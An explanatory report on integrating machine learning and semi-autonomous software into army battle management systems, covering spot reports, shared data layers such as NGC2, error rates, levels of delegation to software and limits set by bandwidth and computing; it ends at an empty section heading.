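# Integrating machine learning and semi-autonomous software into army battle management systems

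## What a battle management system does and what learning software adds

A battle management system is software that shows a military force's situation and supports planning, orders and coordination, from headquarters down to vehicles and soldiers. The user sees a map with symbols for friendly and enemy units. The software also contains message forms, order templates and tables of fuel and ammunition. *Accelerated Command*, a 2019 Australian Army essay by Lee, describes it as an electronic replacement for, or complement to, voice radio and paper. In Lee's account, the whole system also includes the radio network that carries the data, and the training, repair and supply that keep everything running.

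The software supports command and control, which is a commander's exercise of authority over assigned forces, along with the people, procedures and equipment that make it possible. *The Army's Command-and-Control Reboot* (McFarlane, Ellis and Evans, 2026) describes it as how an army decides, passes on orders, coordinates its units and keeps them working towards one goal. People do most of this work. The U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), names people as the most important component of a command and control system, ahead of processes, networks and command posts.

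By 2017, a US Army research centre was already studying how to add machine learning to its command systems (Hennig, Schwartz and Bailey, *Mission Command on Semi-Automatic*, 2017). In machine learning, developers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. The path of a report through an army shows where machine learning could help.

### From the scout to division headquarters and back

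An army is organized into echelons, which are levels of the hierarchy such as company, battalion, brigade, division or corps. According to the United States Institute of Peace handbook *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, three to five squads make a platoon, three to five platoons a company, and three to five companies a battalion. A brigade usually has up to five or six battalions, and a division has two to five brigades. With five battalions to a brigade, a division headquarters has between 270 and about 3,100 squads and crews under it, and any of them may have something to report.

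Suppose a scout team sees four enemy armoured vehicles beside a river at ten past six in the morning. In a US brigade built around the Stryker, a wheeled armoured vehicle, the team would belong to the cavalry squadron, a battalion-sized unit that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) lists as the brigade's element for reconnaissance and finding targets. The scouts send a spot report, a short message in a fixed format. *Request and Report Formats*, an appendix to an older US Army manual, describes the spot report as common to all echelons. The acronym SALUTE stands for its six items: size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. Army Study Guide's *Report Intelligence Information*, an unofficial copy of a US soldier's training task, requires soldiers to report all six within five minutes of the sighting.

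The report goes from the scouts' troop (a company-sized unit) to the squadron, the brigade and then the division. At each headquarters, someone reads the message, checks that the location makes sense, plots a symbol and decides whether to pass the report on. Someone also has to work out whether another team's report of four vehicles a kilometre away refers to the same four. A mistake can put eight vehicles on the map when there are only four, or leave a second column off it.

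Commanders limit the reports they receive by naming priority intelligence requirements in advance. These are the few facts about the enemy that they need for a coming decision. A report that enemy armour has reached a river goes up to the division commander at once if the commander has asked for it, but otherwise it may stop at brigade. Under U.S. Army doctrine, units can also report vital facts that nobody requested, and an incomplete report now is better than a complete one that arrives too late.

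The sighting then appears on the common operating picture, a shared map display of friendly forces, reported enemy forces, terrain and plans. Each enemy symbol marks a reported position, which can be out of date. If this report waits five minutes at each of four headquarters, it is twenty minutes old when the division plots it, and vehicles moving at 20 kilometres an hour have gone nearly seven kilometres. The same doctrine also lists inaccurate reports, missing terrain data and enemy deception as sources of error in the picture.

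At division, the staff, who are the officers who advise the commander and prepare the plans, use the report to develop courses of action. A course of action is a candidate plan for a mission that sets out who does what, where and when. Here, a brigade could block the crossing, artillery could strike the vehicles, or the division could wait to learn whether the four vehicles are the head of something larger. An officer or a piece of software may also make a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider an object for attack. A nomination is not a decision to attack, and much of the argument about software in these systems is about keeping the two separate.

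If the commander decides to block the crossing, the order gains detail as it passes down. The division tells a brigade to keep the far bank closed until noon and explains why. The brigade assigns a battalion its ground, and the battalion places its companies. Under US doctrine, an order should state the task and its purpose and leave the method to the subordinate. It also sets control measures, such as boundaries between units, so that neighbouring units do not fire on each other. Meanwhile, somebody must send ammunition forward, and somebody else must keep helicopters and drones out of the path of the shells. The scouts also get an order, probably to stay where they are and keep watching. The division uses their next report to check whether its plan still suits what the enemy is doing.

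### Separate programs and their replacements

In older systems, the officers handling that one report worked in different programs. *Army leaders* (2026), a U.S. Army statement from the end of a desert trial in July, describes these command systems as fragmented, each centred on a single function such as fires (artillery and other long-range attack), logistics or airspace management. The artillery's program is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System. Intelligence staffs had their own programs. Pomerleau's *How the Army hopes to accelerate decision-making* (2017) reported that such "stovepiped" systems had caused trouble in past wars and in the wars then under way.

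Where two programs could not exchange data, a person read a location off one screen and typed it into another. The first digit in an eight-figure military grid reference counts tens of kilometres, so one wrong key can make an enemy column appear ten kilometres from its reported location. Some of the underlying radio equipment is also old. Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps was only then handing in a network that the Army began to field in 2004.

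Separate programs inconvenience people and hinder machine learning even more, because a model can use only the data that reaches it in a format it accepts. The newer systems are therefore built on a data layer, which is the shared store and set of formats that all applications use to read and write battlefield information.

- Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's programme to replace its separate command systems, and by October 2026 the Army was delivering its software to I Corps, the headquarters for US soldiers in the Indo-Pacific, as Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported.
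- Asgard is the British Army's digital targeting network, to which soldiers on an exercise in Kenya connected two tracked robots as forward scouts, according to Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*.
- Delta is the Ukrainian forces' system for putting reports from drones, sensors and units on one digital map, part of a wider effort at integration that RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from the London defence institute, counts as a significant development.

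West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network*, makes clear that the tenfold gain in Szondy's title is the robot maker's own figure. RUSI judges that seamlessly connecting any sensor to any weapon is still more a vision than a reality.

With these systems, the first step of the scout's report can already be digital. The U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* reports that in February 2026 forward observers, the soldiers who find targets for artillery, used an NGC2 prototype to send a fire request from an observation post in Hawaii. But a shared store helps only those who can reach it, so armies must plan for degraded communications, meaning links that are jammed, intermittent, slow or absent. One remedy is edge computing, which means running the software on computers carried by units in the field instead of in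 a distant data centre. An older remedy, the one in U.S. Army doctrine, is a paper map with overlays, which takes training to use well.

### What software can do with the report

The battle management systems that Lee surveyed in 2019 displayed and transmitted information, but people at every echelon still made the decisions, drafted the orders and planned the tasks. Developers can add several quite different kinds of software to these systems, and sellers tend to call all of them AI.

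The simplest technique is a fixed rule. For example, a programmer can write a rule that puts any request for artillery fire within 500 metres of a marked hospital on hold and alerts an officer. Another rule can raise an alarm when a spot report matches one of the commander's priority requirements. Fixed rules run fast and need little computing power, but they cannot handle anything that nobody can specify in advance, such as what a tank looks like under a net.

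Optimisation suits problems with many permitted answers and a clear measure of which is best. Blocking the river crossing takes fuel and ammunition, and a planner may have a dozen trucks, four routes and three battalions to supply. The program searches for the assignment that takes the fewest hours on the road without overloading any truck or leaving any battalion short. Hennig and colleagues described a related early tool, the Energy Aware Mission Planning Tool, which was to select supply routes and calculate the fuel that a course of action would consume. They left recommendations about where to resupply, and with which vehicles, to later work. The quality of an optimiser's answer depends on the measure it uses, and a program that minimises only time on the road may choose a route that the enemy is watching.

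Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, is suited to images and radio signals. Such a network can mark the parts of a drone's video of the river bank that are likely to contain vehicles. Maven, the software with which US forces manage and partly automate their targeting, and Delta both use image recognition. A network of the same family can estimate which type of radar or jammer produced a recorded radio emission. In the scouts' case, this analysis could confirm the sighting or find the rest of the column.

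A large language model is a deep-learning model trained on text that can answer questions, draft plans and call other software. Its most obvious use in a headquarters is to condense a night's spot reports into a page for the morning briefing. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant on a handbook and a mission report and found the summaries good. Their wider list of uses came largely from questioning GPT-4 Turbo about itself, which is weak evidence of what it can do, and that model is several generations old. They also found that when they repeated a conversation on another day, the answers had changed for no apparent reason. This can still happen. Language models usually choose each next word with some randomness, so two officers who ask the same question may get different summaries unless the developers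 turn the randomness off.

Semi-autonomous software joins such pieces together. Once a person sets the task, it carries out a bounded series of steps by itself, stopping for a person at fixed points. For the report from the river, it might search for duplicates, request a drone flight over the grid reference, run the recognition network on the video, draft a message to the brigade, and then wait. A human is "in the loop" if the software needs approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it. Lee imagined a version for 2035 that would interpret a commander's plan, send warning orders to supply robots and draft the fire plan, with human approval needed only for lethal force. Each added step is another chance of failure. If five independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, all five succeed only about 77% of the time.

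### Written rules and learned functions

Unlike rules and optimisers, recognition networks and language models are not based on statements that somebody wrote down, which changes what an army can know about them before relying on them.

An officer who has never programmed can read the hospital rule and object that 500 metres is too little for rockets. A tester can check it at 499 and 501 metres. The rule can still lead to harm if the hospital is missing from the database or if nobody foresaw a field clinic in a school, and a system with millions of lines of such code will have faults that no one has found. But once a fault appears, an engineer can trace it to a line of code and change it.

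Software learns to recognise a tank from labelled examples, not from rules that a programmer writes. Developers collect images, and people label the ones that contain tanks. A training program passes the images through a network whose output depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights. It compares each output with the label, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the average error is small. The result is a learned function that takes an image and returns a score. The developers then choose a threshold, and scores above it raise an alarm.

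Such a function makes errors, and its error rate can be misleading. A network might catch 95 per cent of vehicles and raise a false alarm on only 1 per cent of empty image tiles. If a drone delivers 10,000 tiles, of which 20 contain a vehicle, the network finds 19 of those 20 but also flags about 100 of the 9,980 empty tiles, so roughly one alarm in six is real. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more vehicles. No setting removes both kinds of error, and which kind is worse depends on whether the alarm sends a drone for a second look or starts a target nomination. People may also fail to catch these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

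The error rate also applies only to data like the data used to measure it. A network trained on summer images from one region may do much worse in snow, with a new camera, or on vehicles under branches. A difference between the training data and the data in use that lowers a model's accuracy is called distribution shift. In war the shift is partly deliberate, because an enemy who learns what the network recognises will change how their vehicles look.

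A reviewer also cannot check the function line by line. The code that runs the network is short and readable, but the network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, and no single weight means "tank" or "tractor". Researchers can probe a network and sometimes find what a part of it responds to, but this falls far short of an inspection that could rule out a wrong answer on the next image. To correct errors with tractors, an engineer adds examples and trains the network again. This may fix those errors but disrupt something that used to work, so testing has to start over.

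Evidence from trials, organised as an assurance case, takes the place of reading the code. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in stated conditions. For the recognition network, the stated use might be to suggest where a drone should look next, and the conditions might name the camera, the season and the types of vehicle. Trial results for that use would not justify using the same network to nominate targets. Developers can also surround an opaque learned function with written rules that a reviewer can read, such as one that keeps any detection off the common operating picture until a second sensor or a person has confirmed it.

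## Choosing which tasks to give to software, and how far

An assurance case needs a stated use, so before engineers build anything, an army has to decide which headquarters tasks the software will take on, and how much of each. "AI for planning" is too broad, because planning at a division includes adding up fuel, guessing what the enemy commander wants and choosing the brigade that will take the heaviest losses. Software that does the first of these well may be no help with the others.

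### Matching software to a problem

RAND, an American research organisation, worked out a method for choosing tasks at the request of the US Air Force's research laboratory. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, compare two sets of ratings, one for the problem and one for the software. The analyst rates the problem from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics, and a higher number means a harder problem:

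- Time: how fast a staff must plan and replan, and how soon past experience goes out of date.
- Complexity: how many situations and actions are possible, and how far the parts of the problem depend on each other.
- Information: how scarce the data are for training and testing, how much clutter or concealment hides the signal, how unpredictable the results of an action are, how unclear the goals are, and how much about the enemy is unknown.
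- Importance: what the force stands to lose or gain.

The analyst then rates each candidate program on eight capabilities. Computational efficiency means the program stays fast as the problem grows, and data efficiency means it needs few examples. Soundness means it returns only plans that units can carry out, and optimality means it finds the best of them. Robustness means it behaves reasonably in conditions nobody foresaw, and learning means it improves with training or experience. Explainability means an expert can understand why it gave a certain output, and assuredness means an expert can establish that it works as intended.

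To connect the two lists, RAND invited 50 AI researchers to judge how much each capability matters for each characteristic. Of the 80 possible pairs, 36 came out as extremely important. Robustness mattered that much for nine of the ten characteristics, and assuredness for seven. A program's suitability score adds up the products of the ratings over those 36 pairs:

$$S = \sum_{(i,j)\in K} p_i\,c_j$$

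Here $p_i$ is the problem's rating on characteristic $i$, $c_j$ is the program's rating on capability $j$, and $K$ is the set of important pairs. In planning a day's air attacks, for example, three characteristics call for computational efficiency, and each has a rating of 2. A program rated 4 for computational efficiency earns 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 points from these three pairs.

A supplier's success in a game is weak evidence that its software will succeed at a headquarters task. RAND rated ten games that AI researchers use as tests and ten military processes, three of them from the Army. The median game had two or three of the ten difficulties, and the median military process had nine. The Army's military decision-making process, the procedure that a staff follows from receiving a mission to issuing an order, scored 3 out of 4 for scarcity of data because staffs do not standardise or routinely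 record what it produces.

The total score deserves less trust. When Walsh and colleagues applied the formula to chess, an old search technique scored 85 and AlphaZero, DeepMind's learning program, scored 33, although AlphaZero is the stronger player. They defend this by arguing that the method is for real-world problems, where explanation and assurance matter. That is fair, but the score then does not measure how well a program does the task. Adding up the ratings also lets several strengths hide one fatal weakness. The ratings work better as a checklist of missing capabilities. None of the ten AI systems that RAND rated was a large language model, so an army choosing today has to make new ratings for its candidates.

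### Three trials of the method

RAND tried the method on three Air Force problems, including the daily air attack plan, which matches aircraft and tankers to missions and keeps two shifts of planners busy for 24 hours. For a test with 50 missions, 20 aircraft and four tankers, Walsh and colleagues compared an optimiser with a simple rule that schedules the most valuable mission first, then the next, until the aircraft run out. The rule took two seconds to produce a plan within 17% of the best possible value. The optimiser needed ten minutes to find a better plan and ten hours to come within 2% of the best possible value. The optimiser also made much better use of the tankers, refuelling 7.5 missions per tanker flight, compared with 2.6 for the rule.

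The rule scored 199 for suitability and the optimiser 176. A combination, in which the optimiser starts from the rule's plan, scored 200. The one-point lead is not meaningful, but the combination is still sensible because planners get a usable plan at once and a better one if they have time. Neither program learns from data, which is relevant when a supplier proposes a neural network for a scheduling problem.

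To study sensor management, RAND modified the video game StarCraft II so that an aircraft had to position itself to tell whether each of two moving ground units was friend or foe. With a perfect sensor, a learning program mastered this in about 50 hours of game time. With a sensor that was unreliable at a distance, the same program had not learned to watch both units after 200 hours. It learned to do so when a second program, with the sensor's error rates built in, advised it where to fly.

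The third problem was rescuing a downed aircrew, a form of personnel recovery. Such rescues are too rare to supply training data, so an expert estimated how strongly each condition, such as control of the air, helps or hinders each action. Software then used the estimates to play the rescuers' 30 feasible strategies against the enemy's 27. The expert and software together scored 192, compared with 138 for human planners alone. However, those scores come from the rating formula, and the software assumed a perfectly rational enemy.

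A combination did best each time, though only the StarCraft trial showed this by directly comparing running programs. RAND's suggestion to give software suitable subtasks within a larger process seems right, but an army must still decide how much freedom the software has in each subtask.

### A scale of delegation

Engineers have long graded automation by how much it leaves to people. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its five levels to an older scale by Sheridan and Verplank. For a headquarters, five steps are also enough. Suppose that the scouts have reported four vehicles by the river and somebody should send a drone to look:

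1. The software informs. It shows that the sighting is unconfirmed and that a drone is free.
2. It recommends. It proposes a drone and a route, and an officer writes the order.
3. It acts after approval. It drafts the order and sends it once an officer approves.
4. It acts unless stopped. It displays the order and sends it after two minutes unless an officer cancels.
5. It acts alone. It sends the order, and an officer can read about it in the log.

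A person is in the loop at level 3, where the software acts only with an officer's approval, and on the loop at level 4, where it acts unless the officer stops it. This difference is larger than it looks, because if the officer is asleep, overloaded or cut off, level 4 software goes ahead with everything that level 3 software would have held for approval.

A single system will need several levels of automation at once. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, as summarised in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and allowed a different degree of automation for each. For instance, software could merge duplicate reports of vehicles on its own but only recommend what to do about the vehicles. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for Brazil's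 armed forces, varies the limits by type of use. Software agents would have the most freedom in consolidating logistics and maintenance data. In tactical use they could only raise alerts and make suggestions, and people would directly control anything that affects weapons. These limits are easy to enforce but coarse, since tactical use includes both moving a drone and firing a gun.

### What justifies a higher level

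An army can decide more precisely what to delegate by looking at four properties of the task. Advocates of automation usually raise one of these, the time available. Delegation helps when people cannot finish the work before the result is useless. Urgency makes an army want to delegate, but it doesn't show whether the software is good enough.

The severity of an error and whether anyone can reverse it matter more. A wasted drone flight uses some battery life and perhaps an hour, but nobody can call back a shell after it has been fired.

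Machine learning software can become less accurate when the data it receives in use differ from the data it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. Developers therefore need representative data for training, and testers need a separate representative set to measure how often the software is wrong.

Finally, approval protects the force only if a person can check the output faster than they could do the task. A supply officer can check a proposed truck route against the map in a minute. If checking takes as long as doing the task, the officer either saves no time or approves without looking. Summaries are harder to check, because although a person can quickly compare each sentence with the report behind it, they have to read all the reports to find out what the summary omits.

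*HAIF* (2026), a framework for civilian teams in which people and AI share work, uses similar criteria and adds a rule that armies could well adopt. Software counts as unproven on every new type of task, however capable it is in general, and its rating can rise only with evidence from its use at lower levels of autonomy.

### Four tasks scored

The table scores tasks for a division that has held the same river line for six weeks. A 3 means that the criterion is a strong reason to delegate the task, and a 1 means that it is a reason not to. The scores are illustrative judgements, and a real headquarters would have to justify its own.

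| Task | Time pressure | Errors cheap and reversible | Representative data | Quick to check | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the night's reports | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3: acts after approval |
| Predicting ammunition demand | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4: acts unless stopped |
| Proposing courses of action | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2: recommends |
| Nominating targets | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2: recommends |

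The lowest of the scores for errors, data and checking sets the highest level the software can be given. A 3 permits level 4, a 2 permits level 3, and a 1 permits level 2. Two 1s leave the software at level 1. Time pressure never raises the limit; the army considers it only when deciding whether the software is worth having. Level 5 is for chores such as deleting exact copies of a message, where a mistake wastes a minute of somebody's time. Using the lowest score prevents a strength from making up for a weakness that ought to be decisive, as can happen with RAND's sum.

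A software-drafted summary that omits an enemy column could mislead the commander, so an officer reads the draft before releasing it and can check it against the original reports. Ammunition forecasting can be automated further because the same guns have fired from the same positions for six weeks, a reserve covers one bad day, and the supply officer only has to compare one figure per battalion with yesterday's. The software can send the resupply request at six each evening unless that officer stops it.

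Developing courses of action suits software less well because few usable records of past plans exist. Staff can quickly reject a plan that sends tanks through a swamp, but they have to work through a plausible plan to find out whether it is good. The software need not choose a single plan for this task. *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director's Future Ventures (FY21)* (Hung, Hare and colleagues, 2022) suggests that in uncertain situations a range of near-optimal solutions may help people more than a single "optimal" one. Experiments are needed to determine how good such plans are.

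Target nomination has the greatest time pressure, since the vehicles may leave within minutes, but it is still limited to level 2 because an attack based on a wrong nomination cannot be undone. An analyst can confirm in seconds that an image shows a vehicle, but needs longer to rule out a decoy or identify anyone standing next to it. Rules on human judgement over the use of force may require a limit below level 2, regardless of the scores.

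Now the division receives orders to attack across the river. Its guns will fire at rates that appear nowhere in six weeks of defensive records, so the data score for ammunition falls from 3 to 1. Yesterday's figure is no longer much of a check on the forecast, and a shortage is harder to correct because everything must cross one bridge. The limit drops from level 4 to level 2, where the software still offers a forecast but the supply officer writes the request. The software has not changed and may show no sign of trouble, so someone has to lower the level deliberately. The natural place to do this is in the attack order, next to the new unit boundaries.

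### Redesigning the headquarters instead

Scoring tasks in this way takes the staff's existing steps as given. The US Army's Automated Planning Framework does the same. Hung and colleagues describe it as adding a digital plan, a plan-writing tool and a progress monitor to the military decision-making process. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), from the Army Research Laboratory and an Army battle laboratory, proposes a more radical redesign of command and control as a partnership in which people's roles change as the software improves. It rejects both software that merely helps staffs with their present tasks and machines that replace the staff.

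If a plan takes twelve hours and drafting the courses of action takes three of those, software that drafts them instantly still leaves nine hours of work. To save much more time, a staff has to merge steps or run them side by side. Officers now develop courses of action first and then analyse them. In the system that McDowell and colleagues imagine, software would estimate the consequences of each choice while the staff were still making it, and would develop matching plans for several echelons together. If jamming cut the links between units, each unit's local copy of the software would estimate what the other units knew and were likely to do. CSIS, a Washington research institute, likewise calls for smaller, AI-enabled staffs in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, partly because large central headquarters are vulnerable to attack.

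The evidence for redesign is thin, however. McDowell and colleagues illustrate their system with invented accounts by future soldiers, and they report no trial of it. They also warn that new technology often replaces repetition, group discussion and restating an idea in other words, a danger that applies to their own plan. These habits look inefficient, but in their view they build the shared understanding that lets separated units work towards one goal.

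*"New" Challenges for Future C2* (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of briefing. In a confirmation briefing, subordinate commanders restate the mission and the commander's intent, which exposes misunderstandings before anyone moves. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out their part. The paper links a friendly-fire attack on US Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 to communication that relied on radio without face-to-face briefings. Software that sent a finished plan to every echelon at once could save the hour that such a briefing takes, but a battalion commander's misunderstanding of the mission could then go unnoticed.

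The Conversation's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) supports redesigning staffs, but calls for stress tests of the new staffs under cyber and electronic attack, and for officers who know how AI agents work and how to build them. Few armies could meet the second requirement soon.

Fitting software into existing steps is the better way to start. A headquarters can compare a step with and without the software, lower the level of automation when conditions change, and do the step by hand when the computers fail. But this approach may leave an army with fast versions of steps that nobody would design today. McDowell and colleagues themselves expect that such tools could begin as aids in a system that people largely run, so the two sides disagree less about the next few years than about the long-term goal. Staffs can record their plans, the alternatives they rejected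 and the results in a standard form. Those records would supply data that planning software now lacks and show which steps changed a decision. Before removing a step, an army should run exercises without it and ask subordinate commanders what they think their orders mean.

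## Data, computers and radio links

Planning software can use recorded plans, drone video, fuel returns and scouts' spot reports only if it can access them. A neural network that recognises vehicles also depends on parts that are not machine learning: a camera, a computer to run on, a radio link to send its results, and a data store where other programs can find them. Without the link and the store, even a good model's detections stay on the computer that produced them.

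### Four layers, from the radio up

NGC2 has four layers. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, lists them from top to bottom as application, data, infrastructure and transport. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, which led the prototyping, explains them from the bottom up in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*. His order makes it easier to follow a piece of data. Suppose a drone films the four vehicles by the river.

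The transport layer moves data between users through radios, satellite terminals and private 5G networks. Here it carries the drone's video to an army vehicle a few kilometres away. Many of the radios form a mesh, in which each radio can relay its neighbours' traffic, so units can still exchange data when their headquarters goes offline. A radio maker told The Washington Times (2026) that the mesh also hides command posts, because a command truck's radio looks the same to an enemy scanner as a gun's. A truck that transmits far more than a gun may still stand out.

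The infrastructure layer consists of computers and storage, from a server in a vehicle to a cloud data centre. Ellis also calls it the integration layer, because the separate feeds come together there. The vehicle's server runs the recognition network on the drone's video, and the network draws four boxes on the image and gives each a score.

In the data layer, software records the detection in a shared format with a time and a position, compares it with the scouts' report, and sends copies to other headquarters. The application layer holds the programs that soldiers see, such as the map. An intelligence officer notices a new symbol on the map, opens the drone image and judges whether the network's label is right. Ellis wants soldiers to work in this top layer without struggling with the data or the radios underneath.

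*How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (ASDNews, 2025), a supplier's account, describes a trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 2025. Models that soldiers had trained with industry's help picked out T-72 tanks in drone video. A second application marked the tanks as hostile, and a mesh network carried the result to the soldiers coordinating artillery, who reviewed it and decided to strike. The same models then compared images from before and after the strike to check for a hit.

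Identifying a tank in an image as a T-72 does not establish that it is hostile, because both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s. A data layer should store the tank's type and allegiance separately, with the source of each, so that an officer who doubts either can see where it came from.

### What the data layer has to do

A shared format is the most basic requirement. One program may record a position as a grid reference and another as latitude and longitude. Translating directly between every pair of $n$ programs takes $n(n-1)$ one-way translators. NGC2 had more than 40 applications by the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Forty programs would need 1,560 translators. With a shared format, each program needs one translator in and one out, so 40 programs would need 80.

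Converting units and coordinates between systems is easier than reconciling what terms mean. If one service marks a vehicle "destroyed" when it burns and another when it stops moving, their counts will differ even if their data formats match. This is one reason armies have found it so hard to use each other's data. In a trial around the start of February 2026, an Army howitzer used Marine Corps data to fire at a target the Marine Corps had supplied. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that such integration sounds easy but has historically been "shockingly difficult".

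The data layer must also work out when two reports describe the same object. Suppose the scouts report four vehicles at 06:10 and a drone detects four vehicles a kilometre away at 06:15. The sightings can be of the same group only if the vehicles could have covered the distance:

$$d \le v\,\Delta t + e_1 + e_2$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the reported positions, $v$ is the vehicles' top speed, $\Delta t$ is the time between the sightings, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the position errors. At 20 km/h, the vehicles could drive about 1.7 kilometres in five minutes. With an error of 100 metres in each position, the same vehicles could be reported up to about 1.9 kilometres apart. The two reports could therefore describe the same four vehicles or a different four, so the software also has to compare types, numbers and direction of travel. The safest design links the two reports and keeps both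 originals, so that an officer can undo a bad match.

If a scout team's message reaches division both through brigade and directly over the mesh network, it can look like two independent sightings. A system that maps a detection only after a second source confirms it would then count the copy as confirmation, even if the original report was mistaken. Every report therefore needs an identification number and a record of its origin, and every translation and summary must preserve both.

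Access rights determine who can read or change each record. According to AFCEA, NGC2's applications come in two versions, one for secret data and one for sensitive but unclassified data. Working with allies complicates access further, and British and Australian forces joined the 4th Infantry Division's trials in early 2026. Language models add to the problem because they mix their sources. If a model summarises nine reports that an ally may read and one that the ally may not, information from the tenth can appear anywhere in the summary. The data layer has to filter the reports before the model reads them, or give the whole summary the strictest label of any report it draws on.

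The hardest job is merging data after a broken link is restored, because each headquarters has been changing its own copy in the meantime. New sightings are easy to merge because the software can add them to the shared data. Changes to the same record are harder. Suppose both copies show 1,000 litres of fuel at a depot. Division promises 600 litres to one battalion, leaving 400 on its copy, and the cut-off brigade promises 500 to another, leaving 500 on its own. A rule that keeps the latest figure will show either 400 or 500 litres left, when the depot is actually 100 litres short of what was promised. If the data layer stores each promise as a separate entry, it can add them up and warn the supply officer of the shortfall.

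Orders and requests need expiry times. A request for artillery fire that has waited in a radio's queue for 40 minutes must not reach the guns as if it were new.

In June 2026, the Army chose a common data layer for the two divisions that had been testing rival prototypes. According to DVIDS, the US military's news distribution service, the layer includes a "data mesh" that shares data between field computers and the cloud, registries that catalogue the available data and services, tools that convert formats, and a federation function that connects separate data stores. *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who runs the programme office, expects divisions to differ least in the data layer and most in transport. A division spread across Pacific islands needs different radios from one in Colorado, but both can use the same definition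 of a tank in their data.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

Suppose that a report of a vehicle moving at 30 km/h is six minutes old when an officer looks at the map. Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so the vehicle may have moved

$$r = v\,t = 30\ \text{km/h} \times 0.1\ \text{h} = 3\ \text{km}.$$

A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel three kilometres in the six minutes after its position is reported. If it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 square kilometres. After twelve minutes the radius is six kilometres and the area is about 113 square kilometres, since doubling the delay quadruples the area to search. If the vehicle is on a single road through a swamp, an officer has much less to search, but a shell aimed at the vehicle's symbol on the map would still probably miss.

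The map can show uncertainty about a vehicle's position by drawing a growing ring around its symbol or fading the symbol with age, but only if the record includes the time when somebody saw the vehicle. A carelessly built system may store only the time when the message arrived, so a report that spent six minutes in a queue looks new. The data layer should keep both times. It also needs accurate clocks on every computer, which are harder to maintain when the enemy jams the satellite signals that many clocks depend on.

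*Data Orders* (Sun and Cheng, 2026), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, describes a joint exercise in which the network was down and a drone could not send back its data. Engineers had to wait for it to land, take out the memory card and load the data into a computer. By the time the data reached the command post, it was too late to act on it. The article says that drones can now transmit during flight, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in reporting progress.

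Not all data ages this fast. A bridge reported yesterday is probably still there, and a dug-in gun may stay for hours. A sensible data layer gives each type of object its own time limit. Any model that uses the data also needs to know how old it is. For example, a program that predicts an enemy column's route will do badly if it treats old positions as current.

### Large models far away and small ones nearby

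A data centre can run a much larger model than a vehicle can. Col. Chris Anderson, the Army's project manager for data and AI, says in Heininger (2025), *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, that storage and computing hardly limit AI at the strategic level but limit it far more on the front line.

Memory is one limit on which language models a soldier's tablet can run. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Engineers can round the weights to half a byte each, which cuts this to 35 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate, and 35 gigabytes is still too much for the tablet. A model with 3 billion weights, rounded the same way, needs only 1.5 gigabytes and will fit, but it will usually be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

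A computer turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. A machine that draws 300 watts empties a 1.5-kilowatt-hour battery in five hours and warms its surroundings like a small heater. A sealed case keeps out dust but traps that heat, and a processor that gets too hot slows down or stops.

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, often determines where a function should run. If a drone's video needs four megabits per second and a jammed link carries only 100 kilobits per second, each minute of video takes 40 minutes to send. A 500-byte message giving the number of vehicles, their location and the time takes 0.04 seconds. Image recognition should therefore run near the camera. But an officer at headquarters cannot check the message without an image, so the software should attach a small picture of each vehicle. Each 50-kilobyte picture takes four seconds to send.

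Sending less also makes a unit harder to find. Lawrence reports that in Ukraine even very small signals can lead to an attack within minutes.

Text, by contrast, takes little bandwidth to send, but the best models for summarising it are large. Five hundred spot reports of a kilobyte each would cross the same poor link in 40 seconds. It therefore makes sense to run summaries and planning at a rear headquarters or data centre while the link works, with a smaller model or a human reader at the front as a fallback.

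The Army also wants to adapt models in the field. Joe Welch, who is in charge of its command and control purchases, told Heininger that developers and soldiers should be able to fine-tune models there by training them further on local data. This could reduce distribution shift when a unit moves from desert to forest. But two battalions may soon be running different models under the same name, and trial results for one would no longer apply to the other. Each detection should therefore include the version number of the model that produced it.

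### What each function does when the link fails

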